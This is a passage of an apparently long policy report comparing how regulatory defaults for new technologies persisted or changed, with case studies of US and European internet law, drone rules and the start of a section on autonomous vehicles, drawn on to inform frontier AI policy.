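Whether Congress repeals a major law outright depends heavily on party politics. *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015) describes work by Ragusa and Birkhead, who used newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. Under their model, a standard increase in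 party unity raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it, when Republicans took over Congress in 1995 after decades as the weaker party. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

Ragusa and Birkhead also found that repeal became less likely as the House and Senate moved further apart, as veto player theory predicts. Disagreement when a law is passed has the opposite effect. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined how soon Congress amended significant laws and found that those passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. A unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it, while members of a divided one have to compromise and may reopen the bargain later. A law that needed votes from both parties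 may therefore be harder to pass and also easier to amend, so broad support may not settle a question.

The 2010 Affordable Care Act is still in force, but Scheffler (2024) describes several of its most consequential provisions as "ghosts" because Congress or the courts later repealed them or cut them back. Some never took effect, and some disappeared with little public attention. The courts also came close to invalidating the whole act more than once. Whether researchers would call the act persistent therefore depends on whether they count changes to its major provisions or record only that it still exists.

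The same difference in measurement explains much of the apparent conflict between the federal studies and the referendum results. Howell and Berry counted alterations as well as terminations, whereas Freitas-Groff asked whether any version of a policy remained. The federal studies also follow only programmes and laws that Congress enacted. A programme might have a high risk of change every year and still exist only because of one close vote, if nobody would have created it later. Detecting that requires data on bills that narrowly failed. Research on executive orders has the same gap. Presidents revoke orders even less often than voters and legislatures reverse the policies in Freitas-Groff's data, but the revocation rate doesn't show whether another president would have issued the same order.

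### Applying the results to new technology

None of these studies samples technology regulation as a category. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics, but he had too few cases in any one area, such as pollution rules, to tell whether that area differs. Using his 40-point figure as a forecast for frontier AI would therefore be a mistake. His results are more useful for judging which features of AI policy should make a first decision matter more or less.

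One such feature is public attention. Frontier AI gets a lot of it, so the first decisions about it should be easier to reopen than a typical state referendum. But attention can fall after a law passes or a prominent bill fails, even if the technology keeps advancing. Some AI rules are also much less visible than others. Voters may follow a fight over whether to license models but never hear about the definition of which models need a licence, so the definition could be more likely to last.

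The form of the decision also matters. In a referendum, voters accept or reject one text. Whether a developer needs permission before release is also a yes-or-no question, but a legislature can adjust almost everything around it, including which models need review, how long the review takes and what the developer has to submit. That makes AI policy more like tax policy, where a defeated proposal often comes back weaker. A licensing bill might fail and return as a duty to notify the government, which would make the rules stricter but still let developers release models without permission.

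The referendum data also suggest that defeats are easier to reverse than victories. About 40% of the narrowly rejected policies were in force a century later, while about 20% of the narrowly approved ones were no longer in force. This doesn't show that permit requirements are easier to introduce than to abolish, because the sample mixes measures that tightened rules with measures that loosened them.

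Many technologies had no early vote, and a regression discontinuity design is of little use for studying proposals that nobody made. Freitas-Groff's larger estimate for successful campaigns is more relevant to these cases. It suggests that a few people can have a lasting effect by deciding whether to propose a policy, particularly when no one else would have proposed it.

Freitas-Groff's century-long horizon is the hardest part of his work to apply to AI. A state income tax works in much the same way after a hundred years, but a rule about AI models might not outlast the next change in how companies build them. He suggests that policies are now so durable politically that technological change may be the more common reason they stop mattering.

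## The internet: from a ban on commerce to a permissive regime

The internet's ban on commercial use, which complicates Thierer's "born free" account, began with its first network, ARPANET. The US Defense Department opened ARPANET in 1969 for official use only. When a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation advertised new computers to several hundred ARPANET users in 1978, a military official called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rules.

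The National Science Foundation (NSF) built NSFNET in the mid-1980s to connect researchers to its supercomputers. Living Internet's *Usenet Newsgroups Security* reproduces the June 1992 version of the network's acceptable use policy, which reserved the backbone (the long-distance trunk that joined regional networks) for open research and education. A company's research staff could use the backbone for open scholarly work, but use for any other purpose was "not acceptable".

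### How the ban ended

Accounts differ on when the ban ended. NSF's history dated the change to March 1991, but Press (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, noted that the June 1992 policy contradicts this. Another message in the same discussion, also titled *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, describes a subtler change in June 1990, when the stated purpose widened from "scientific research and other scholarly activities" to research and education.

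Businesses started selling internet access before the wording changed. PSINet began selling connections in January 1990, and in 1991 several providers set up an exchange where they could pass commercial traffic to one another without using NSF's backbone. They needed no permit, because NSF's policy was a condition for using the network it funded, and the law already allowed commercial traffic on private networks by default. The practical obstacle was that they could not use the free national backbone for most of their customers' traffic.

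In 1992, Congress authorized NSF to support networks that also carried substantial traffic unrelated to research and education, but the policy survived. In December 1993, somebody suggested dropping it because very few people obeyed it (Cook, 1993, *what has NSF done to follow congressional AUP mandate?*). Steve Wolff, who directed NSFNET, replied that it should go when there was nothing left for it to apply to, or when NSF could properly spend its research money on other purposes. NSF met the first condition on April 30, 1995, when it shut down the backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers. The ban ended much as Freitas-Groff suspects many policies do, through a change in technology that left it with nothing to govern.

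### The telephone rules underneath

Private data networks still depended on telephone lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated telephone companies as common carriers, which had to serve all customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In 1966, the FCC began considering whether computer services that used those lines should face similar rules.

*The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) reviews the three proceedings that followed. In Computer I, the FCC tried to separate machines that ran communications networks from machines that processed data, which became harder as computers took on both jobs. In Computer II, decided in 1980, it classified services instead. A "basic" service carried a customer's message unchanged, while an "enhanced" service did more, such as storing or processing it. Only basic services had to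 follow common-carrier rules. In Computer III, the FCC kept this distinction but changed how it stopped telephone companies from favouring their own enhanced services.

An online service such as CompuServe therefore needed no licence and could set its own prices. From 1983, the FCC also exempted enhanced services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local ones. It proposed ending this exemption in 1987 but gave up after computer users protested against what they called a "modem tax". This is an early example of a permissive rule gaining defenders, as Pierson's theory of policy feedback predicts.

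The freedom of data services also depended on strict rules for telephone companies. A household in 1995 could dial any internet provider because the telephone company had to connect the call. Public Knowledge, a campaign group, argues that the split between basic and enhanced services made sense only on the assumption that common carriers would always provide the underlying network. Cannon concludes that the FCC may not have "invented the Internet" but did contribute to its success, which would mean that regulation deserves part of the credit.

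### How the permissive regime was made

*A Brief History of Internet Regulation* (Ehrlich, 2014) describes how the Telecommunications Act of 1996 wrote the FCC's distinction into statute. The act renamed "enhanced" services "information services". It also contained the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online.

The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* in 1997. The government had compared the internet to broadcasting, where the Court had allowed tighter control of speech. The justices rejected the comparison, partly because broadcasting had a long history of government regulation and the internet did not. That reasoning created a direct form of lock-in by making the internet's lightly regulated past a legal argument against regulating it later.

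Section 230, another part of the same act, survived. It responded to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed some bad posts faced more legal risk than one that removed none. Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it separately protects good-faith moderation. From the start, these protections did not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

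The courts decided how far the shield extended. In 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained to AOL, but new posts kept appearing. Under ordinary libel law, a bookseller who knows a book is defamatory can be liable for continuing to sell it. Zeran argued that AOL was in the same position once he had complained. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997, reasoning that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about, and other courts followed. The statute does not mention booksellers or notice, so a different panel could plausibly have read it more narrowly.

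The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, also from 1997, advised governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid undue restrictions. It was not binding, but Congress soon took a similar approach. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access or taxes that discriminated against online commerce. Congress renewed the moratorium repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

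Vetoes cannot explain why the moratorium survived, because the law had a sunset clause and the House, the Senate or the president could have ended it by refusing to renew it. Either its beneficiaries defended it well or legislators in any period would have disliked taxing internet access, which would be a constant cause rather than lock-in. The clearer sign of lock-in is that, for almost 22 years, a state's power to tax access depended on whether it was already doing so in 1998. An exemption let Texas and a few other states that were continue until 2020.

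### Network neutrality

Network neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites and services. Dial-up customers had a version of it through the telephone rules. As households moved to cable, the FCC ruled in 2002 that cable internet access was an information service, which freed it from common-carrier duties. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in the *Brand X* case in 2005, as Rich recounts, and the FCC soon classified broadband over telephone lines the same way.

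The FCC then tried to restore some of the lost obligations. R Street Institute's *The FCC's computer inquiries* traces the agency's first net neutrality principles to the openness rules of the Computer Inquiries. The binding rules changed whenever control of the commission changed.

| Year | FCC decision | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Banned blocking and unreasonable discrimination, but kept broadband an information service | Judges struck down the main rules in 2014 |
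| 2015 | Reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted stricter rules | Judges upheld the order in 2016 |
| 2017 | Reversed the classification and repealed most of the rules | Judges upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but rejected a blanket ban on state rules |
| 2024 | Restored the 2015 approach | Judges struck it down in January 2025 |

In the 2025 ruling, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that broadband is an information service under the definitions in the 1996 act. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of those definitions, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. A future commission that wants neutrality rules will therefore probably need a new statute.

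The dispute over broadband looks more like lock-in than anything else in the internet's history. Twice, a majority of FCC commissioners wanted to treat broadband as a common carrier. The second time, they lost because of a legal distinction that an earlier commission had made in 1980 for dial-up computing and Congress had copied in 1996. They were in a similar position to railway engineers who had to match a gauge they disliked. But the distinction does not control all broadband regulation. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, which outlasted the federal rules.

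### Exceptions to Section 230

Congress made no major exception to Section 230 for 22 years. The first was a response to Backpage, a classified advertising site. Girls whom traffickers had sold through its advertisements sued the company, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that Section 230 barred their claims. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. In 2018, Congress passed FOSTA, with a Senate vote of 97 to 2. The law removed Section 230's protection against some sex-trafficking claims and created a new federal crime of running a website to promote prostitution.

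FOSTA's results were mixed at best. Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk liability, but federal prosecutors used the new criminal provision only once in the law's first three years. They had seized Backpage under older law a few days before FOSTA took effect.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. The removal duty took effect in May 2026. For this one category, American law now requires platforms to act on notice, much as Zeran had wanted. But the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and victims gain no right to sue a platform that ignores them.

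### Lawsuits over product design

Courts have probably changed Section 230 more than Congress has. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. He argued that the app was a defective product because it had no adequate way to stop this. He lost in a federal appeals court in 2019, as Zeran had two decades earlier. The parents of boys who died in a car travelling at up to 123 miles an hour made a similar argument against Snap, over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. In 2021, another appeals court accepted their theory and let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's own design, not anything a user had posted.

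Thousands of plaintiffs now say that social media companies designed their products to be addictive. In March 2026, in the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman and awarded $6 million. Meta argues that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed.

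In August, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. So if a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case, the company must generally wait until the case ends to appeal. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, call early dismissal the whole point of the law, because the cost of litigation alone could make a small website delete lawful posts. The ruling did not decide which design claims Section 230 bars, as EPIC, a group that supported the plaintiffs, acknowledges in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The lower court had already found that it bars some of them.

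Two weeks later, Meta agreed to settle with a coalition of more than fifty attorneys general. The terms, which need a court's approval, resemble regulation. Users under 18 would by default be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift these limits, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). Meta would also have to estimate users' ages and accept an independent auditor.

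*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $5 billion of the settlement's possible $17.1 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms. If those companies do, Meta's own limits also become stricter. A company that is alone in restricting teenagers' use may lose them to competitors, so Meta has reason to want the same rules for everyone. Callander's theory allows for an established company to support regulation in this way.

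### Repeal bills and age limits

Section 230 has many critics in Congress, but Democrats have generally complained that platforms remove too little content and Republicans that they remove too much. Under the veto model, this disagreement keeps the existing law in place.

The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), introduced by five Republicans and five Democrats, would get around this by repealing the section two years after enactment. Doing nothing would no longer preserve the old law, so legislators who wanted to keep part of the shield would have to agree on a replacement before the deadline. After the verdicts of March 2026, Senator Dick Durbin, a sponsor, urged Congress to end the section, but Congress has not passed the bill.

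Narrower bills have come closer to passing. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026. A Senate committee then advanced four bills, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". The chambers disagree over a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to young users. Both want a stricter law than the current one, so the simple veto model predicts a compromise. Limited time and Senate procedure may explain why none has passed. In October, one senator, Rand Paul, blocked an attempt to pass the Kids Online Safety Act quickly.

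By mid-November, supporters of another bill had turned to the annual defence act as a way to pass it. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that a proposed amendment would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

Age limits show that even a constitutional barrier can weaken. After *Reno*, Congress passed a narrower law in 1998 to keep minors away from commercial pornography online, but the courts never let it take effect. In June 2025, 28 years after *Reno*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. By then, smartphones and streaming had given children much easier access to such material, and many states had passed similar laws. Age limits on social media are harder to defend in court because most of what minors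 see there is lawful for them. This makes Meta's agreement to check ages more valuable to the states than the size of its payments might suggest.

### Europe's different shield

The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 made the permissive default explicit. It forbids member states to require prior authorization for a service merely because it operates online, so a national parliament cannot introduce a general permit for websites. It also protected companies that hosted other people's content, provided they did not know the content was illegal or removed it quickly once they knew. Zeran had asked for roughly this rule three years earlier.

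Later European laws added duties around that shield.

| Law | Main new duty | Existing liability shield |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA (US, 2018) | Avoid knowingly assisting sex trafficking or promoting prostitution | Narrowed |
| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | Handle reports of illegal content; the largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to society | Kept |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to children | Kept |
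| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Kept |

None of these laws makes a company wait for approval before it launches a service. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and since July 2025 pornographic sites have had to use effective age checks.

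These laws weaken the claim that a permissive start leaves governments unable to act. Europe imposed risk assessments and audits on some of the world's richest companies after two decades of light rules. A platform can keep operating while it carries out an assessment, so the new duties threatened existing businesses much less than a permit requirement would have, which may have made them easier to impose.

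The difference between European and American liability rules is better evidence of lock-in. The technology and most of the leading companies are the same, yet hosts notified of illegal content still generally lose their protection from liability in Europe and keep it in the United States. The First Amendment explains part of this difference, because American courts would limit liability for speech even without Section 230. It can't explain all of it, because American copyright law has used a notice-and-removal system since 1998.

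### The four questions

The United States and Europe permitted online services by default in the 1990s and still do. NSFNET's ban on commercial use gave way to open use within a few years, but that was a change in one funder's conditions. The legal rules for online services tightened slowly. The first major exception to Section 230 came 22 years after the law was enacted, and the Digital Services Act came 22 years after the e-Commerce Directive.

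Who regulates the internet has changed more than the permissive default has. The FCC chose early on not to regulate data services, and most oversight of platforms now comes from the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and juries in the United States, and from the European Commission and Ofcom in Europe. Visible harms caused several of the changes, including FOSTA and the design lawsuits. The reversals on network neutrality instead came from changes in party control of the FCC, whose statute was ambiguous.

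### Did the permissive start help the industry or delay remedies?

Supporters of the American approach point out that the world's largest internet companies grew up under it. Section 230 plausibly helped companies that depend on users' posts, because a site with millions of contributors could not check every post for libel. But Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Section 230 became law, and AOL already had about five million subscribers by then. The United States also had a large market with one main language, plentiful venture capital and cheap local calls.

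European internet companies did not need permits either, so the permissive default cannot explain why American ones grew larger. America's stronger liability shield might explain part of the difference. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC in the mid-1990s, credits active policy. AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) summarizes his account, in which government replaced regulated monopolies with competition, auctioned radio spectrum and opened foreign markets. Hundt is assessing his own record, but a government that did nothing would have left the telephone monopolies in place.

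The argument that the regime delayed remedies is more direct, at least for some people. Zeran and Herrick each knew what was happening to them and told the company involved, but both lost in court because of Section 230.

Section 230 is harder to blame for the long wait over addictive design. Researchers still dispute how much social media harms teenagers, and smartphones made heavy use possible only around 2010. Europe had a weaker liability shield but did not act much sooner. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor interviewed in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), thinks the companies have decent defences on causation, because a plaintiff must show that a particular feature harmed her. More verdicts would help show whether such claims could have succeeded years ago without the shield, but most of the test cases have settled. The first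 trials in cases brought by school districts begin in February 2027.

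## Drones: one machine under two opposite defaults

The internet's permissive default never changed, so its history can't show what the opposite default would have led to. Drones come closer to a controlled comparison. For years in the United States, anyone could fly a small drone over a field for fun, but the same flight, with the same chance of hitting something, needed federal authorization if a farmer was paying for the photographs.

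### How payment came to matter

Hobbyists had flown radio-controlled models for decades when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published voluntary guidance for them in 1981. It advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from schools, hospitals and spectators. Some businesses later treated this guidance as permission to fly commercially. AOPA, an association of private pilots, was pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace. In *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), it told members they faced a "three-dimensional minefield".

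The FAA rejected the businesses' reading in a notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007). Nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority". For hobbyists, the 1981 guidance counted as that authority. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, as it would for any other aircraft. But the FAA was issuing only experimental certificates, and none of the five allowed flights for pay.

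Congress had not chosen either default with drones in mind. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 covered any flying device "now known or hereafter invented", which was broad enough to put commercial drones under a permit requirement half a century later. It is less clear why hobbyists were, in practice, free to fly without a permit. The FAA later argued that it had chosen not to enforce the rules against them, while John Taylor, a hobbyist who sued the agency, maintained that model aircraft had never legally been aircraft. The appeals judge Merrick Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, found it unnecessary to settle the question.

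### The Pirker case

Raphael Pirker challenged the FAA's authority over commercial drones. In October 2011, he flew a small drone around the University of Virginia to take aerial photographs and video for a client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles, close to an active heliport, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. It fined him $10,000 for reckless flying.

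An administrative judge dismissed the case in March 2014, reasoning that if Pirker's drone was legally an aircraft, a paper plane would be one too. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals of FAA penalties, reversed the decision that November, holding in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that an aircraft is any device used for flight, "manned or unmanned, large or small." Pirker later settled for $1,100 without a ruling on whether he had been reckless.

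If the first decision had stood, commercial drones might have been permitted by default until Congress or the FAA wrote new rules. The Board's reading also weakened hobbyists' legal position, because the definition of an aircraft made no exception for models.

### From exemptions to a general rule

By then, Congress had given the FAA a way to let some businesses fly drones. Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 allowed the government to exempt drones from the airworthiness requirement while the agency worked on general rules. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014.

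The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) reports that some applicants waited as long as 215 days. In spring 2015, the FAA hired contractors and began using a template for applications that resembled earlier ones, and monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May. Even so, by April 2016 the agency had approved only about 4,600 of more than 15,000 petitions (General Aviation News, 2016). Aerial photography was the most common use.

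Under the faster process, operators still needed permission, but the system had started to work like a registry. The FAA relied on what applicants wrote and did not verify that they met or understood the conditions. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found operators flying without the required pilot's licence. Lawyers filed many of the applications, so the FAA sometimes had only the lawyer's address.

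In June 2016, the FAA issued a general rule, Part 107, for drones under 55 pounds. Commercial pilots had to pass an aeronautical knowledge test, keep the drone in sight and fly only in daylight or twilight. They no longer needed an airworthiness certificate or an individual exemption. The rule works like a driving licence, in that the government approves the person but doesn't review each business or, in most places, each flight.

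The change let many more people fly for pay. The FAA's list of *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* has 5,541 entries, while its *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) reports 481,760 certified remote pilots, or about 87 for every exemption.

### Congress protects hobbyists, then changes its mind

Section 336 of the same 2012 act turned the FAA's lenient treatment of hobbyists into law. It barred the agency from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the flight met certain conditions. The owner had to follow a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines, give way to crewed aircraft and notify the airport when flying within five miles of it. The FAA could still penalise dangerous flying.

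In December 2015, the FAA nevertheless required hobbyists to register. Registration cost $5 and required little more than giving contact details and marking the drone with a number, but people who refused risked fines and up to three years in prison. John Taylor sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for model aircraft. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2017) wrote that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler" and added that Congress was free to change the law.

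Congress restored registration about seven months later through the annual defence act, and it repealed Section 336 in October 2018. Pierson observes that legislators may try to bind their successors, but Section 336's protection lasted less than seven years.

Hobbyists can still fly without a pilot certificate if they follow a list of statutory conditions. They must pass a free online safety test, but it is not very demanding because they can correct wrong answers until they pass. The larger change is near airports, where the default for hobbyists switched to requiring permission. The 2012 law required them to give notice, but the FAA must now authorise their flights in controlled airspace in advance.

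In January 2021, the FAA adopted Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023), from GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that the FAA also issued a rule that month allowing some flights at night and over people without individual waivers. Commercial rules had loosened while hobby rules had tightened, and hobbyists and businesses now had to follow the same identification rule.

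### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Most flights beyond the pilot's sight still require permission. Companies need these flights for long-distance deliveries and inspecting pipelines or power lines. A pilot who can't see the drone needs some other way to avoid aircraft, and the technology to do this automatically developed slowly.

Companies can apply for waivers from Part 107, including for flights beyond the pilot's sight. GAO found that the FAA received 17,098 requests for waivers of all kinds between fiscal years 2019 and 2021 and approved about 20% of them. The FAA denied 63%, mostly because the applications were incomplete, according to officials. But more than half of the 15 industry groups that GAO interviewed said the FAA had not explained clearly what it wanted. One described a process of trial and error in which applicants proposed safety measures, then waited to learn whether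 they were good enough.

Delivery companies generally need an air carrier certificate as well. By September 2022, the FAA had received 48 requests and issued only four certificates. The trade site DRONELIFE reported that average processing times later fell from 2.5 years to between six and eight months. Although the default did not change, approvals for flights beyond sight, across all the routes to permission, rose 22-fold from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

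In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flying drones beyond the operator's visual line of sight. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). The agency's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) presents the proposal as a replacement for case-by-case waivers. These flights still wouldn't be permitted by default, because the proposed requirements include operational authorizations (FAA, *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)*, 2025). But companies would have a standard way to get permission instead of having to argue for an exception.

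The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on December 3, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the White House had been reviewing it since July 10 and that the legal deadline was December 7. The FAA had published the proposal almost a year late. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need a waiver or exemption, according to GAO's *FAA Planning Efforts Should Address How Drones Will Communicate* (2026).

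One disputed provision would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. This would reverse the usual priority in the air and give some owners of older aircraft a reason to buy new equipment. The FAA reopened public comment on the subject in January 2026. Private pilots helped shape the 2007 restrictions, and their interests still complicate the attempt to loosen those rules.

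### What caused the changes

Growth in drone numbers pushed the two sets of rules in opposite directions. In 2014, the FAA expected roughly 7,500 active drones within five years, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014). Owners filed more than 500,000 registrations in the first year after the 2015 rule. Individual exemptions were impractical at that scale, so growth helped loosen the commercial rules. Growth also made voluntary guidance for hobbyists harder to defend, because many new owners had never belonged to a model aircraft club.

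Hobby drones became much more popular, yet their owners lost legal protection. This is some evidence against the theory that wide use entrenches a permissive default. The owners may have lost protection partly because people who bought camera drones in shops were less organised than the older clubs or the commercial operators.

Near misses were a more immediate reason to register hobbyists. Reported drone sightings rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015, and about a fifth of the reports put the drone within 500 feet of an aircraft. Kavanaugh's opinion describes registration as a response to the rise in safety incidents. But these reports are poor evidence of how many aircraft were in danger. When the crew of a United Airlines flight reported hitting a drone near San Diego in April 2026, the FAA and the airline found no physical evidence of a collision, according to Autonomy Global's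 *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*.

No fatal crash forced any of the main changes. In one confirmed collision, in September 2017, a drone that a hobbyist was flying beyond his line of sight hit an Army helicopter near New York, damaging it without hurting anyone. Congress restored registration less than three months later, but the collision may not have been the reason, because Congress was already under pressure to respond to Taylor's victory.

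Commercial drone companies also lobbied for both looser and stricter rules. They wanted easier rules for themselves, but in 2018 a trade group, the Commercial Drone Alliance, campaigned to repeal the hobbyists' protection. A tracking system would be much less useful for managing traffic if it left out most drones. The repeal burdened hobbyists rather than the companies.

Security worries added to the case for Remote ID, because police couldn't easily tell who was flying a suspicious drone. GAO describes unauthorised flights near airports as both a safety and a security threat. Safety and security motives are hard to separate for Remote ID, since the same signal helps with both. Security was much more clearly the reason for limits on foreign-made drones.

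### A restriction from telecommunications law

Drones use radio, so a new model generally needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission before a company can sell it in the United States. In December 2025, the commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to a list of equipment it considers a national security risk, which made new models on the list ineligible for authorization. The restriction mainly affected DJI, the Chinese manufacturer that dominates the American market, but it also covered drones from friendly countries. In January 2026, the commission exempted some models until the start of 2027, including ones the Defense Department had cleared.

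The restriction let people keep flying drones they already owned and let shops keep selling models the commission had already authorised. Exempting existing products made the change easier to introduce, as it had with the 2009 tobacco law. The restriction still closed much of the market to new products, for hobbyists and businesses alike, without changing the FAA's flight rules.

It also didn't depend on how aviation law first treated drones. The government already had a permit system for radio equipment, originally meant largely to prevent interference, and laws enacted in 2020 and 2021 let the commission use it for security. Officials can similarly apply export law to AI models that need no permit for release at home.

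### The four questions

The answers differ for the three kinds of flight.

| | For fun, in sight | For pay, in sight | Beyond the pilot's sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the default change? | Only in controlled airspace, where authorization replaced notice | Yes, in 2016: individual exemptions gave way to a general rule for certified pilots | No |
| Did stringency change? | Rose, through registration, a safety test and Remote ID | Mostly fell, though Remote ID added a duty | Fell in practice as approvals became faster |
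| Did the authority change? | Still the FAA, though Congress barred new rules from 2012 to 2018 | Still the FAA | Still the FAA |
| What caused the change, and how long did it take? | Growth, near misses and lobbying; the bar on new rules lasted under seven years | Growth and demand from businesses; nine years from the 2007 notice | Demand and better technology; the default has lasted 19 years since the notice |

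For new foreign-made models, the communications commission now also has a decisive say over what companies can sell, whatever the purpose of the flight.

Most of the gap between the rules for hobbyists and businesses closed in about a decade, which suggests that the two original defaults weren't firmly locked in. Thierer's complaint that regulators "build and freeze" therefore fits ordinary commercial flights poorly. It fits flights beyond the pilot's sight better, although danger could also explain that delay. Danger explains the original split less well, since payment doesn't make a drone more likely to fall. Commercial pilots may fly more often and over busier places, but a rule about where and how people fly could have addressed that directly.

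### Europe sorts drones by risk

The European Union adopted something close to such a rule. According to GAO, its regulations have covered hobby and commercial flights together since the end of 2020, dividing them into three categories by risk. Low-risk "open" flights need no authorization but must stay within set limits. Medium-risk "specific" flights need approval from a national authority, based on a risk assessment. High-risk "certified" flights need certification and licensing, much as conventional aviation does. A hobbyist and an estate agent's photographer who make the same low-risk flight are in the same category.

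The United States still separates recreational drones from other small drones, and the FAA's 2026 forecast counts them under different legal provisions. This distinction may be a small case of lock-in, because American law has kept it after most of the practical differences disappeared, while European regulators writing a new system did without it. It may also have survived because hobbyists like having an easier test and it places little burden on everyone else.

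Europe rebuilt its drone rules around risk, but like the United States it still generally requires authorization for flights beyond the pilot's sight. This is evidence against lock-in, because it suggests that the American requirement is partly a response to the danger of collision. However, the two systems aren't fully independent. Both grew out of conventional aviation law, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 already required special authorization for a pilotless aircraft to fly over another country. Since November 2025, Canada has allowed certified pilots to make some lower-risk flights beyond sight without a special certificate for each operation, which is some evidence that the requirement can be relaxed.

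## Autonomous vehicles: permissive and permit-based states compared

One federal agency regulates American drones, but each state decides who may drive on its roads. A company testing driverless cars could therefore need a permit in San Francisco but not in Phoenix, even for the same car.

### A vehicle and a driver at once

American law requires people to get a licence before driving alone, but it lets manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles, though it has tested them for compliance since 1968 and can order recalls. Europe also requires a licence to drive alone, but there, as Borson and Xu point out, a national authority must certify each vehicle model.

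Driving software could fall under either tradition, as equipment that the maker certifies or as a driver that the state licenses. When Google revealed its self-driving project in 2010, no American law settled the question, and many people assumed such cars were illegal.

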